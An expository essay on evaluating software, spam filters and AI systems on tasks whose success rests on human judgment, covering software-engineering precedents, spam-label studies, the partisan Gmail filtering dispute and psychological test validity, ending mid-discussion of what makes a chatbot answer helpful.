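# Evaluating software and AI on tasks where success is a matter of human judgment

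## Tasks a procedure can check and tasks a person must judge

Evaluating a program or an AI system means finding out how well it does what people want. For some systems this is close to arithmetic, but for others it depends on what particular people like, need or will tolerate, and people disagree about that with one another and sometimes with their own earlier judgments. Software engineers were writing about this difference by around 1980. It matters more now that AI models write essays and give advice, because the quality of an essay is much harder to establish than the correctness of a sum.

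One program sorts a list of numbers, and another moves a person's unwanted mail into a spam folder. The sorting program worked on a given list if no number in the output is smaller than the one before it and the output contains exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as before. The second condition is needed because a program that always returns an empty list meets the first. A few lines of code can check both, and if two people reach different verdicts, one of them has made a mistake. They only have to agree beforehand on what "in order" means, which is trivial for numbers and a little less so for names, since Danes put "Østergaard" after "Zimmer" and an English index puts it among the O's.

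Suppose a spam filter moves a shoe shop's weekly offer to the spam folder. We can establish who sent the message, whether the discount is real and whether the recipient ticked a box two years ago, and still not know whether the filter was right, because that depends on whether the recipient wants the offer. Someone waiting for a sale wants it, but someone who once bought a pair of boots and forgot about the shop does not. Messages that some recipients reasonably call spam and others reasonably want are usually called gray mail.

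Sorting is a checkable task because a fixed procedure can decide whether it succeeded, and everyone concerned accepts that procedure. The success of mail filtering depends on what some person or group judges good, wanted or acceptable, so it is a judgment-dependent task. Acceptance matters because a procedure can return an answer every time without making a task checkable. For example, anyone can write a procedure that labels a message as spam if it has at least four exclamation marks, but no recipient will regard its answer as final.

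Evaluators use the same terms for both kinds of task, so the difference is easy to miss. A rater is a person who labels, scores or compares outputs. A label is the verdict on one item, such as "spam" or "4 out of 5". Ground truth is the set of labels that an evaluation treats as correct. A metric is a rule for turning results into a number, such as the share of messages on which a spam filter agrees with the labels. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a metric, used to compare systems. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, the AI engineer Chip Huyen describes how evaluation works in fraud detection. Analysts mark past transactions as fraudulent or legitimate, the model makes predictions for the same transactions, and the evaluator compares the two. Because the transactions are already labeled, the analysts don't have to review every prediction.

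For computer code, the ground truth can come from the problem itself. HumanEval, an OpenAI benchmark, gives a model a short description of a function and runs the model's code on cases with known answers. In one problem, which Huyen reproduces, the model must write a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. For the list 1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0, 2.2, the function must return "true" at a threshold of 0.3 and "false" at 0.05, and it must also pass five more cases. The metric, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes every case. A model that solves five out of ten problems with three attempts at each has a pass@3 of 50 percent.

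Anyone who can subtract can derive those answers from the description, but nobody can derive the right label for the shoe shop's offer from its text. Although a spam filter's 98 percent and a coding model's 50 percent are both shares of items passed, the filter's figure measures agreement with a rater's recorded judgments.

### Three precedents from software engineering

Barry Boehm, a software engineer, put the matter in 1984 as a pair of questions, which *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* recommends for their brevity. In verification the engineer asks "am I building the product right?" In validation the engineer asks "am I building the right product?" Imagine a mail filter with the specification "move every message from a sender outside the address book to the spam folder". The filter may pass verification without a single error, and its owner will never see the letter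 from the new landlord. Boehm's pair makes room for a failure of this kind, where the program matches the specification and the specification does not match what anybody needed. (AI researchers now use "verification" more loosely, for any checking of an answer.)

Meir Lehman, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, had already drawn a finer division. Lehman had studied how large systems such as IBM's OS/360 changed from release to release and wanted to explain why the changes never stopped. Lehman's explanation, published in 1980, divides programs into three types. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), quotes the definitions. A formal specification completely defines what an S-program must do, and the programmer's sole concern is to satisfy it. Sorting is an example, once someone has fixed the order. A P-program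 solves a real-world problem, such as predicting the weather, where any statement of the problem is an approximation and partly reflects the outlook of whoever wrote it. If the forecasts are poor, the program has to change, however faithfully it follows its equations. An E-program mechanises a human or social activity and becomes part of the world it models. According to *Lehman's Categories of Software Systems* (Pryce, 2017), running an E-type system changes the world it models, whereas running a P-type system does not. A weather program is P-type because running it does not change the weather. A mail filter is E-type because senders reword their messages to get past it and recipients stop looking in the spam folder.

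In *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, Lehman and Ramil (2001) set the P-type aside because the other two types could cover it, and distinguished those two by what makes a program acceptable. An S-type program is acceptable if it is correct, in the mathematical sense, with respect to its specification, and any property that the specification omits is a "don't care". An E-type program is acceptable if its results satisfy users and other stakeholders, possibly only for the moment. A proof of correctness for an E-type program may therefore be formally sound but useless, while a program that violates its specification may serve people well enough, as Lehman had remarked in 1980. Lehman, Wernick and colleagues (2006) returned to all three types and refined them in *Evolution in software systems*.

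Lehman (2000), in *Approach to a Theory of Software Process and Software Evolution*, tried to turn the point about satisfaction into a theorem. Every E-type program is finite, but the part of the world it deals with has infinitely many attributes, so the program leaves infinitely many out. Lehman treats each omission as an assumption, in effect that the attribute makes no difference, and counts the assumption as invalid if human observers find the program unsatisfactory for a reason connected with it. The work is a short position paper without proofs, and its conclusion rests mostly on its axioms. But Lehman seems right to define an invalid assumption by what human observers find unsatisfactory. Suppose the designers of a mail filter left out the fact that its owner is looking for a job. Nobody can tell from the code whether that omission is harmless, and the owner learns that it isn't when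 a recruiter's message goes missing.

Lehman's E-type also includes programs whose success can be checked without human judgment. A program that orders stock for a warehouse is E-type because it changes the stock levels it models, but its owner may care only about how often a shelf runs empty, which anyone can count.

In software testing, an "oracle" is the means by which testers decide whether a program passed a test. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes the two textbook forms, an expected result and a reference program that generates expected results. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker pointed out that for many programs testers have no oracle, or have one only in principle, because working out the correct output would take too much labour. This is common, since people often write a program to learn an answer they do not have. Weyuker's remedies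 are partial. A tester can have someone write a second program independently and compare the outputs. A mismatch shows that at least one program is wrong, but a match shows less, because both may contain the same mistake. Testers can also often recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. If a program offers a 4,000-kilometre tour of fifty cities as the shortest possible and somebody finds a 3,900-kilometre tour, the program has failed, even though the testers still don't know the length of the shortest tour.

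Weyuker's programs have right answers that the tester cannot get. The mail filter's oracle is its user, who can judge a result in two seconds and is the only authority on whether it is right.

### What makes a check easy

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, came at the subject from the other end and listed what makes a task easy to verify. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives five properties, which Wei offers as a guide to how easily developers can train AI to do the task:

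1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: one can check many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

Finding the smallest hexagon that encloses eleven hexagons of unit size has all five. Most benchmarks lack the fifth because each answer is either right or wrong, but averaging over many items still produces a graded score.

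Only the first property on the list concerns human judgment. Speed and scale concern the time and resources that checking takes, and low noise concerns how well a check detects what it is supposed to detect. HumanEval's seven cases for the threshold function are quick to run and have indisputable answers, but a faulty function could pass all seven and fail on an eighth. Wei's examples also show that a task can have some of these properties without others. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anybody can propose the diet "eat only bison and broccoli" in seconds. Whether it benefits the general population has an objective answer, but finding it would take years. By contrast, a listener can report liking a song before it is over, but there is no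 reason to expect the next listener to agree.

Wei notes that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem in mathematics, and with a good set of test cases, a machine can mark code that would be tedious to read. *Rethinking Verifiability* calls such aids "privileged information" and points out that without the key, checking a competition answer is almost as hard as solving the problem. These aids help less with judgment-dependent tasks. An answer key for spam, for example, is a list of one person's verdicts, so it applies only to that person's mail.

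### Six reasons a task resists checking

"Hard-to-verify tasks", which people who work on AI often treat as a single class, have little in common beyond the lack of an easy check. One taxonomy from an AI safety forum lists nine kinds, and one of its readers thought it especially important to separate tasks that merely take a lot of resources to check from the others. A coarser division into six reasons why tasks are hard to check keeps that separation and is enough for most evaluations of software and AI. Several reasons can apply to the same task.

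- Checking is costly. Huyen's example is the summary of a book. Gibberish is obvious at a glance, but to catch a fluent summary that gets the book wrong, someone may have to read the book.
- The outcome comes late. Wei's diet is a case, and so is a memo on company strategy, which is far easier to assess six months on, when its predictions have or have not come true.
- The judge lacks the skill. Most people can tell that a first-grader's solution to a mathematics problem is wrong, Huyen observes, and few can do the same for a solution at doctoral level.
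- The request is vague. Someone asks for "a fast website" or "a good essay" without having decided what would count as one.
- People's values differ. Two editors read a summary of a parliamentary debate on abortion. They agree that every sentence in it is accurate, and they disagree about whether it is fair, because they attach different importance to what it leaves out.
- The standard belongs to one person. Whether a playlist suits somebody's morning run is for the runner to say, and a panel of musicologists has no standing in the matter.

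One way to tell these apart is to ask whether an evaluator with unlimited time, money and factual knowledge could settle the question. If the difficulty is cost, delay or lack of skill, they could, by reading the book, waiting for the diet trial to finish, or learning the mathematics.

The test can separate these tasks only if "factual knowledge" is restricted. What a person wants is also a fact, so an evaluator who knew every fact would know whether a given customer wants the shoe shop's offer. The test should therefore be run twice. The first pass leaves out the verdicts of the people whose judgment is at issue. If the question still has an answer, the task is checkable in principle and the evaluator lacks the resources to check it. If it has no answer, the second pass includes the verdicts. They provide an answer when the standard is personal, because the customer's word about the customer's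 own mail is final, but not when values clash. Even if the evaluator knows that sixty readers out of a hundred call the summary of the debate fair and forty call it slanted, somebody must still decide whose view counts and how to combine the views, because the facts don't determine either.

A philosopher who believes in moral facts could object that unlimited knowledge would include them and so settle the dispute about fairness too. That may be right, but it changes little in practice, because no evaluator has such facts in a form that both editors would accept.

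A vague request may turn out to be a task a procedure can check or one a person must judge. If someone who asks for a fast website has something definite in mind, a single question will bring it out, and a procedure may then be able to check the site against the answer ("under two seconds on a phone"). Otherwise, they first have to decide what they want, and that decision may rest on taste or values.

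### Five tasks put to the test

The correctness of a 300-page mathematical proof is checkable under this test, because the test assumes unlimited time and training. In practice, the referees may need a year, and perhaps only a dozen living people have the right training. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) counts proofs among the things that are hard to produce and comparatively simple to verify, because mathematicians can use a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument written in a formal language. Somebody must first translate the proof into that language and confirm that the formal statement is the theorem the mathematician had in mind, which is Boehm's validation question on a small scale. Lean does not check whether the proof is elegant or explains why the theorem is true.

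Suppose a forecaster predicts that a city's population will pass twenty million within ten years. An evaluator can check this by waiting, provided that the forecaster specified the city's boundary and the source of the count in advance. A forecast in the form of a probability takes more work to check. If the forecaster gave a 70 percent chance, a single outcome can't show whether that figure was right. The evaluator needs many forecasts made at 70 percent, of which about seven in ten should come true. Collecting them adds to the wait but requires no judgment, as long as people care only about accuracy.

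The readable function is harder to classify. Test cases can check whether it returns the right outputs, and experiments can partly replace taste in judging whether it is readable. For example, one could hide a bug in the function and time how long forty programmers take to find it. With enough money, one could learn precisely how quickly any group of programmers understands any piece of code. But the experimenter still has to choose the group. Code that a specialist understands at a glance may baffle a newcomer, and the longer, more explicit version that helps the newcomer may irritate the specialist. Some programmers would also say that readable code is code one can safely change a year later, which calls for a different experiment. Experiments can therefore answer many questions about readability, but someone still has to decide which of those questions "readable" refers to. Readability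 is close to checkable within a team that has agreed on this, but often not across teams.

A procedure can check much less of what matters in a short story. It can count the words, find the spelling mistakes and, with a little help, confirm that the story ends at sea as the client requested. Two readers can know all of this, and everything about the author and the genre, and still disagree about whether the story is moving or mawkish. Where experienced readers agree, their agreement is useful and an evaluator can measure it. It is still an agreement among judgments, though some people argue that such readers tend to agree and that their agreement amounts to a fact about quality. A client who dislikes the story has made no error that those readers could point to.

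Asking a customer settles whether the shoe shop's promotional email is spam for them, and it takes almost no effort. No amount of research into the sender, the discount or the history of the mailing list would settle it. The blog post *LLM verification* (2025) distinguishes properties whose ground truth is human judgment from those whose ground truth lies in the world, and treats the first kind as easier to verify. This is correct for a single judge and a single item, even though matters of judgment are often assumed to be hard to evaluate. A person can say whether a picture pleases them faster than any laboratory can test a drug. Evaluation becomes harder when it has to cover a million recipients whose verdicts differ, or when a person has to read three hundred pages before judging.

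### Most tasks are mixtures

Most real tasks include both parts a procedure can check and parts a person must judge. A procedure can check much of a mail filter's work, including whether it ever loses a message, handles each one within a second, and correctly recognises forged sender addresses. Wei gives the example of Instagram, whose code takes a team of engineers years to write, while any layperson can quickly verify that the site is working. This is true if "working" means that photographs load and messages arrive. Laypeople can also judge whether the site shows people pictures they are glad to have seen, but their judgments will differ.

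Engineers have long made use of this mixture by separating out the parts that a procedure can check. In the 1980 paper, Lehman held that one can always divide a P- or E-program until every module is an S-program with its own specification. Lehman and Ramil call such modules the bricks of larger systems and recommend giving each programmer an S-type assignment, so that a colleague can judge the result objectively against a written specification. *Rethinking Verifiability* presents a similar idea for AI agents, that a problem which can be verified only weakly as a whole may divide into subproblems that can be verified strongly.

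Dividing a system into parts has limits, however. Lehman and Ramil add that once a system is in use, its S-type bricks operate in the real world and take on E-type characteristics, so their specifications must change as users' needs do. Even if every module of the mail filter meets its specification, the filter as a whole can still hide letters from landlords. And sometimes the whole is easier to check than a part. In Huyen's example, anybody can see who won a chess game, but it takes a strong player to say how good a single move was.

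When an evaluation mixes checked and judged parts, the evaluator must also decide how much each part counts. Suppose a company grades AI-written code and gives 80 percent of the marks for passing tests and 20 percent for readability. Even if the test results are beyond dispute and careful raters agree on readability, the weights still reflect someone's view of what matters in code. A company that expects to maintain the program for a decade could reasonably choose different weights and get a different winner.

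## What counts as spam for a given user

Whether the shoe shop's weekly offer is spam depends first on the definition of spam, and the people who build and test filters use several. A narrow one comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public evaluations of search and filtering software that included spam filters from 2005 to 2007. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) quotes this definition, under which spam is unsolicited, unwanted email sent indiscriminately by someone with "no current relationship with the recipient". An email must meet all of these conditions, so one that the recipient detests is not spam if the recipient once asked for it.

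Gordon Cormack, who ran the evaluation with Thomas Lynam, is also credited with a looser definition. *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (Iqbal, Khan and colleagues, 2022) gives his wording as "unsolicited or unwanted". Because of the "or", a newsletter that somebody signed up for and then tired of can be spam, provided that the old subscription does not count as a current relationship. The same paper reports that Google's definition is broader still and covers any content the user does not want. *TREC 2005 Spam Track* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) had expressly ruled out a definition like Google's, saying that spam was not "whatever the user thinks is spam."

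Every condition in TREC's definition needs some judgment. The customer ticked a box two years ago, but if the shop had ticked it in advance, it is unclear whether the customer solicited the email. A mailing to everyone who bought boots in the past five years is selective compared with one to the whole country, but indiscriminate compared with one to people who like sales. It is also unclear whether buying one pair of boots creates a current relationship. Organisers can settle these points by convention, for example by ruling that a relationship lapses after a year without a purchase, and a clerk with the shop's records could then apply the rule. But no convention can settle whether the offer is unwanted. Google's definition, the simplest of the three to state, has only this condition, so only the recipient can apply it.

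### The public votes on TREC's labels

TREC's organisers had to label mail that other people had received. Their 2005 public collection holds 92,189 messages. The wanted messages ("ham") became public during the investigation of the energy company Enron, and the spam came from a public archive. The organisers ran existing filters over the collection and had people judge the messages on which the filters disagreed.

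In April 2006 John Graham-Cumming, an independent consultant, put all the messages on a website called SpamOrHam and invited the public to vote. Visitors saw a picture of the message as Outlook would display it, along with the raw text, and clicked "This is Spam", "This is Ham" or "I'm not sure". In *SpamOrHam*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reported on the first 207,000 votes, which covered 81,013 messages. The votes supported TREC's label on 74,509 messages, or 92.0 percent (the article prints 91.7), with two or more supporting votes on 53,802 of them and a single vote on the other 20,707. Of the remaining 6,504 messages, 2,992 were ties, 1,894 had a single vote against TREC's label, and 1,618 had several votes, with more against the label than for it. Not counting ties, the public contradicted TREC on 3,512 messages, or 4.3 percent of the total.

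Those contradictions are of different kinds. Many voters mistook a fraudulent PayPal message for a real one, and would presumably have changed their votes if they had known who sent it. Voters also found a message to an alumni mailing list that TREC had wrongly labeled as spam. Several people voted "spam" on marketing mail from US Airways, and it is harder to say that they made a mistake. Graham-Cumming calls the mail legitimate and treats the votes as a sign of human fallibility. The airline did send it, but whether it was spam depends on who received it, and the voters were judging a stranger's mail.

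Graham-Cumming concluded that people mislabel up to 2 percent of messages in large collections, and that testers therefore can't tell whether a filter scoring 99.2 percent is better than one scoring 98.5 percent unless they know the margin of error in the labels.

### Asking the recipients

Microsoft had access to better evidence, because it could ask people about their own mail. Each day its Hotmail Feedback Loop picked incoming messages at random, including messages on their way to the junk folder, and asked the volunteers who had received them to label them as spam or good. (Hotmail deleted mail from known spammers before this stage, so the sample leaves out the most obvious cases.)

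In 2007 Yih, McCann and Kołcz, in *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, used these labels to look for gray mail. They had reason to expect plenty of it, since by one estimate they cite, two-thirds of email users like to receive commercial mail from companies they have dealt with and one-third consider it spam. They compared four ways of detecting it:

- A spam filter is unsure about the message, with an estimated probability of spam near 50 percent.
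- Ten filters, each trained on a different part of the data, give diverging estimates.
- The message resembles mail from senders whose recipients called between 20 and 80 percent of their messages spam.
- The message resembles mail from campaigns (batches of nearly identical messages) with a spam share in the same range.

To score these methods, the researchers read 418 messages and judged 163 of them gray. Mixed campaigns gave the most precise detector, although the ten filters were better for finding almost all the gray mail. A single filter's uncertainty was a poor guide, because a well-disguised message can produce an uncertain result even if every recipient would call it spam. The researchers then trained a separate filter for suspected gray mail, but it reduced missed spam by only about 2 to 6 percent and still classified each message the same way for every recipient.

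In 2008, Chang, Yih and McCann studied the question with more data in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*. They had 2,672,222 labeled messages from two months of 2007, of which 848,153 belonged to campaigns with at least five messages in the sample. Recipients were unanimous about only a third of this campaign mail. Gray mail makes up 21.2 percent of all messages if it includes all the rest, and 8.1 percent if it includes only campaigns in which 20 to 80 percent of messages were labeled spam. The researchers regard these figures as minimums because such a sample misses many small campaigns.

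Chang and colleagues tried treating the minority's labels as errors and replacing them with the majority's. This hardly helped when they changed the training labels, but changing the test labels raised the filter's score considerably. The filter was still the same, and it served no recipient better.

Their own solution combines two estimates. A content model, which all users share, estimates from a message's words how likely it is to be spam. A user model estimates how likely any message to this user is to be spam, whatever it contains:

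P(spam | user) = (s + kq) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of messages the user received during the training period, s is the number of those the user called spam, and q is the share of spam in everybody's mail. The constant k, which the researchers set to 1, pulls the estimate towards q for users with few labels. Multiplying the two estimates has the same effect as giving each user their own threshold.

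The test covered 1,875,321 messages to 197,183 users, all from senders with a mixed record. When the filter wrongly hid 10 percent of good messages, the content model alone caught 38.2 percent of the spam, and the two models together caught 60.8 percent. Chang and colleagues report that up to 40 percent more gray-mail spam was caught at low rates of wrongly hidden mail. Ordinary users don't label all their messages, so the researchers also simulated users who reported only a fifth of the spam that got through. In that simulation, the share of spam caught rose from 37 to 43 percent.

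This is a large gain from a very crude user model. The model reflects only how readily someone calls mail spam, not which kinds of mail they object to, so it can't help a customer who wants shoe offers and hates newsletters. Some of the gain may also have little to do with taste, because senders with a mixed record include forwarding services that pass on plain junk, and some people get more of it than others.

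### The best a shared filter can do

The limit on a filter that treats all users alike follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a share p of a message's recipients call it spam. If the filter hides the message from everyone, it is right for p of them, and if it delivers the message to everyone, it is right for 1 − p. It can't be right for more than max(p, 1 − p). The ceiling for a whole stream of mail is the average of this quantity over all messages, weighted by the number of recipients. If 90 percent of mail is unanimous and 10 percent splits 60/40, the ceiling is

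0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, or 96 percent.

Chang and colleagues calculated the same limit for Hotmail by giving every campaign the label that most of its recipients chose. Even this ideal filter would hide 23,749 messages from people who wanted them and deliver 17,319 to people who called them spam. These 41,068 errors are 1.54 percent of all the mail in the sample, so the highest possible accuracy is about 98.5 percent. (The paper also gives 41,068 as the number of campaigns, probably by mistake.) For campaign mail alone, the error rate is 4.8 percent. The 98.5 percent figure depends on the filter sorting everything outside the detected campaigns perfectly, so any gray mail that the researchers failed to detect would lower it.

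In the example with a ceiling of 96 percent, a filter that scores 95 can gain at most one more point unless its developers start treating users differently. Someone who gets forty messages a day will still find two of them in the wrong place on an average day. The errors may also fall on the same people. If the same 40 percent of recipients are in the minority on every gray message, even the ideal shared filter, which still averages 96 percent, gets a tenth of their mail wrong and makes no mistakes for anyone else.

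### Mistaken clicks

The formula treats every verdict as the person's real judgment, but people also click the wrong button, or click without reading. Cormack and Kołcz tried to measure this with SpamOrHam's votes. For each of 80,476 messages they drew two votes at random. The two disagreed on 10 percent of the messages, and each disagreed with TREC's label on 6.9 percent. If each vote departs from the majority view independently with probability e, two votes disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so a disagreement rate of 10 percent means that e is a little over 5 percent. Cormack and Kołcz put it at 5.2 percent. They also found a systematic difference, with the public calling 59.6 percent of the messages spam and TREC 57.5 percent, possibly because the public had a wider definition in mind.

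Errors of this size can hide what an evaluator wants to measure. The best filter in the study had an error rate of 6.8 percent against public votes and 1.8 percent against TREC's labels. The rate was 0.85 percent against labels that the researchers built by combining the outputs of all the filters, though any errors the filters shared would carry over into those labels. The ranking of the seventeen filters changed much less than the error rates did, with no statistically significant reversals between the rankings based on public votes and on TREC's labels.

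To make these calculations, Cormack and Kołcz defined the true label as the majority opinion of an infinite population of such voters. That definition is reasonable for votes on strangers' mail. But if it were applied to people's own mail, the customer who is waiting for the sale would be wrong by definition to say the shop's email isn't spam whenever most recipients are tired of the shop.

Slips and preferences can look the same in the data. Suppose that 5 percent of labels are slips and that everybody regards a certain campaign as spam. If the campaign has five messages, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one label is wrong, which is enough to bring the campaign to the edge of the 20-to-80 range. If it has twenty messages, at least four labels must be wrong, and the chance of that is below 2 percent. Chang and colleagues' 8.1 percent may therefore include some campaigns that are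 not gray.

Asking the same recipient again is a more direct test, and Cormack and Kołcz suggest having recipients review occasional messages. Recipients who misclicked or believed the fake PayPal message will change their verdict when they look carefully, while those who dislike the shop's offers will give the same verdict again.

Some people report a mailing list as spam because that is quicker than unsubscribing, or because they know that an "unsubscribe" link can confirm their address to a spammer. Such a report is wrong under TREC's definition of spam but correct under Google's. It can still do harm in a shared filter, as Graham-Cumming warned, because if one customer reports the US Airways list to get off it, the filter may quarantine the airline's mail for everyone.

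### The dispute over campaign mail

American politicians have argued since 2020 about whether spam filters favour one party. Before that year's election, Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University opened 102 new accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and subscribed them to the mailing lists of 236 candidates. They collected 318,108 emails in five months. In the accounts they left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6 percent of Republican candidates' mail to spam and 8.2 percent of Democrats' mail. Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of Democratic mail to spam. Outlook filtered 95.8 percent of Democratic mail and 75.4 percent of Republican mail, and Yahoo's gap was 14.2 points. When the researchers compared only messages of similar form or topic, Gmail's gap remained above 40 points.

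However, Gmail responded strongly to its users' actions. In four other accounts, the researchers moved all campaign mail from the spam folder to the inbox every five days. After five rounds, Gmail was sending 5.3 percent of the Republican mail and none of the Democratic mail to spam. Outlook and Yahoo hardly changed.

Nobody owned these accounts, so there were no recipient's wishes to judge a filter against. By TREC's definition none of the mail was spam, because the accounts had subscribed to it, so both parties had a grievance. The untouched accounts can't show whether Gmail was mistaken by Google's definition. The researchers also couldn't see how often real recipients had reported each campaign's mail, and differences in those rates might explain some of the gap.

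The Republican National Committee sued Google in 2022. According to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that later heard the case, the committee alleged that Gmail had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September of that year. The committee also argued that Google should count as a common carrier, like a telephone company, according to MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters*. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, made a different legal argument in an August 2025 letter to Google's parent company. In *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*, Ferguson (2025) argued that consumers expect to hear from the candidates they have chosen, and that blocking one party's messages while delivering similar ones from the other may be an unfair or deceptive practice.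 He relied on press reports and public comments, and warned of a possible investigation.

*Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026) reports a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, which estimated that Republican candidates lost about $117 million to spam filtering in two periods of 2025. People who would have donated after receiving a message probably wanted it. But in one of those periods, the losses occurred on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo at the same time, and the period ended when Google stopped using a common blocklist that was wrongly flagging emails. That looks more like a technical fault than a partisan decision at Google.

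TechRadar's *The FTC thinks Gmail is discriminating with “partisan” spam filters* quotes Google's response to Ferguson that its filters "apply equally" regardless of ideology. Eric Goldman, who writes about internet law, defends Google on broader grounds in *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC’s Lawsuit Over Gmail’s Spam Filter* (2026). He points out that every spam filter is biased, because its purpose is to select, and thinks Republican emails may have triggered the filters because they resembled spam.

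The Republican committee has lost in court so far. A district judge dismissed its suit, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in January 2026, partly on the ground that filtering is a service Google provides to its users. Both courts found that the committee's allegations did not amount to a valid legal claim, so neither held a trial on whether Gmail's filter favours Democrats. The Federal Election Commission dismissed a separate complaint.

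On September 8, 2026, Google changed its practice and began letting campaigns of any party register as verified senders. Greenwood (2026), in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, reports that a campaign must pass identity checks and that users must mark no more than 0.3 percent of its emails as spam over 14 days. Gmail then delivers its messages to the inbox as long as they comply with Google's policies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) quotes reactions from both parties. Will Kiley, of the National Republican Congressional Committee, welcomed a chance for voters to hear from "the candidates they choose to follow". Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, expected a flood of unwanted appeals and called the program "a bad deal for Gmail users".

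The 0.3 percent rule is easy to apply, but it counts spam reports, and many people delete unwanted messages without reporting them. So a campaign could annoy a third of its recipients and still stay under the limit.

The two sides also disagree about what an unbiased filter would do. It might hide equal shares of each party's mail, or treat similar messages alike whoever sent them. Iqbal and colleagues tested for both. But if spam is mail that the recipient does not want, an unbiased filter makes mistakes equally often for Republican and Democratic recipients. To find out whether Gmail does, someone would have to ask its users about their own campaign mail, as Hotmail asked its volunteers.

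## Whether a score measures what it claims to measure

An evaluator can compute a spam filter's accuracy from the verdicts of Hotmail's volunteers, who judged their own mail, or from the votes of SpamOrHam's users, who judged other people's mail. Only the volunteers' verdicts are good evidence of how often the filter does what recipients want, and collecting more SpamOrHam votes would not change that. Psychologists call this a question of validity. They worked on it long before AI researchers did because they also assign scores to qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence, which they call constructs.

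*Living in a Post Validity World* (2021) quotes the professional standards for psychological testing, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Under this definition, a test can be called valid only for a specified use. SpamOrHam's votes, for example, may be excellent evidence of what the public thinks spam looks like.

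### Constructs without a definitive test

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what researchers should investigate before they publish a test. Cronbach and Meehl, who both served on the committee, explained its main new idea, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Some tests have an obvious criterion, or standard of comparison. For example, an employer who has applicants manipulate blocks cares only whether the scores predict something useful, such as later job performance. Construct validation becomes necessary when nobody accepts any single criterion, or any set of tasks, as a full definition of the quality being measured.

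Cronbach and Meehl invent an example in which scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) Anyone who only wants to predict sweating needs no further evidence. A psychologist who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, for example that high scorers care more about academic success. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class, career aims or values, which counts against the academic ambition explanation. None of these findings defines anxiety, but together they make the interpretation credible. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the set of laws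 that connect a construct, such as anxiety, with other constructs and with observations.

They also warn that a criterion may be no better than the test. A researcher might check a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, and then learn that the psychiatrist had rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly for straightening a crooked desk blotter. In AI evaluation, the criterion is often a set of human ratings. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* that human ratings of emotional support are too unstable to serve as a criterion. They had AI models judge the conversations of 49 chatbots about grief, loneliness and similar troubles. Instead of comparing the scores with human ratings, they checked that judges from different model families agreed, that the findings recurred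 with judges other than the main one, and that the scores reproduced a known order of capability. These checks are worth making, but judges that all wrongly scored the same manner as warm could pass them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the checks don't replace a pilot study in which people apply the same criteria.

People who use a construct must also mean the same thing by it. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may persuade one that a test of aggressiveness is valid and the other that it has failed. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that test developers must state their theory clearly enough for others to reject it.

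### Scores and their uses

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, distinguished the scientific question of whether a test adequately measures a characteristic from the ethical question of whether people should use it for a particular purpose, considering the likely social consequences (*Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment*, 1979). By 1995, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he treated both questions as parts of one overall judgment about how people interpret and use scores, and concluded that "validity judgments are value judgments".

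Messick names two ways a measure can fail. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the construct. In construct-irrelevant variance, the scores also reflect something outside it. For example, a history test with difficult wording gives weak readers scores that understate their knowledge of history. The same difficulty becomes relevant if an employer uses the test to fill a job that requires both history and reading, so what counts as irrelevant depends on the intended interpretation of the scores.

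### "Helpful answer" at four levels

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish four levels in going from an idea to a number: the background concept, the systematized concept, the indicator and the score. They wrote for political scientists, who score countries on qualities such as democracy, but the same levels apply when a company wants to know whether its chatbot gives helpful answers.

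The background concept covers everything people mean by a term. A helpful answer may do what the asker requested, save time, teach something, offer comfort, or tell people what they would rather not hear. Drawing up this list already requires a value judgment about whether to include only the asker's wishes or other people's as well. For example, a pupil may ask a chatbot for an essay when the teacher wants the pupil to learn to write one.

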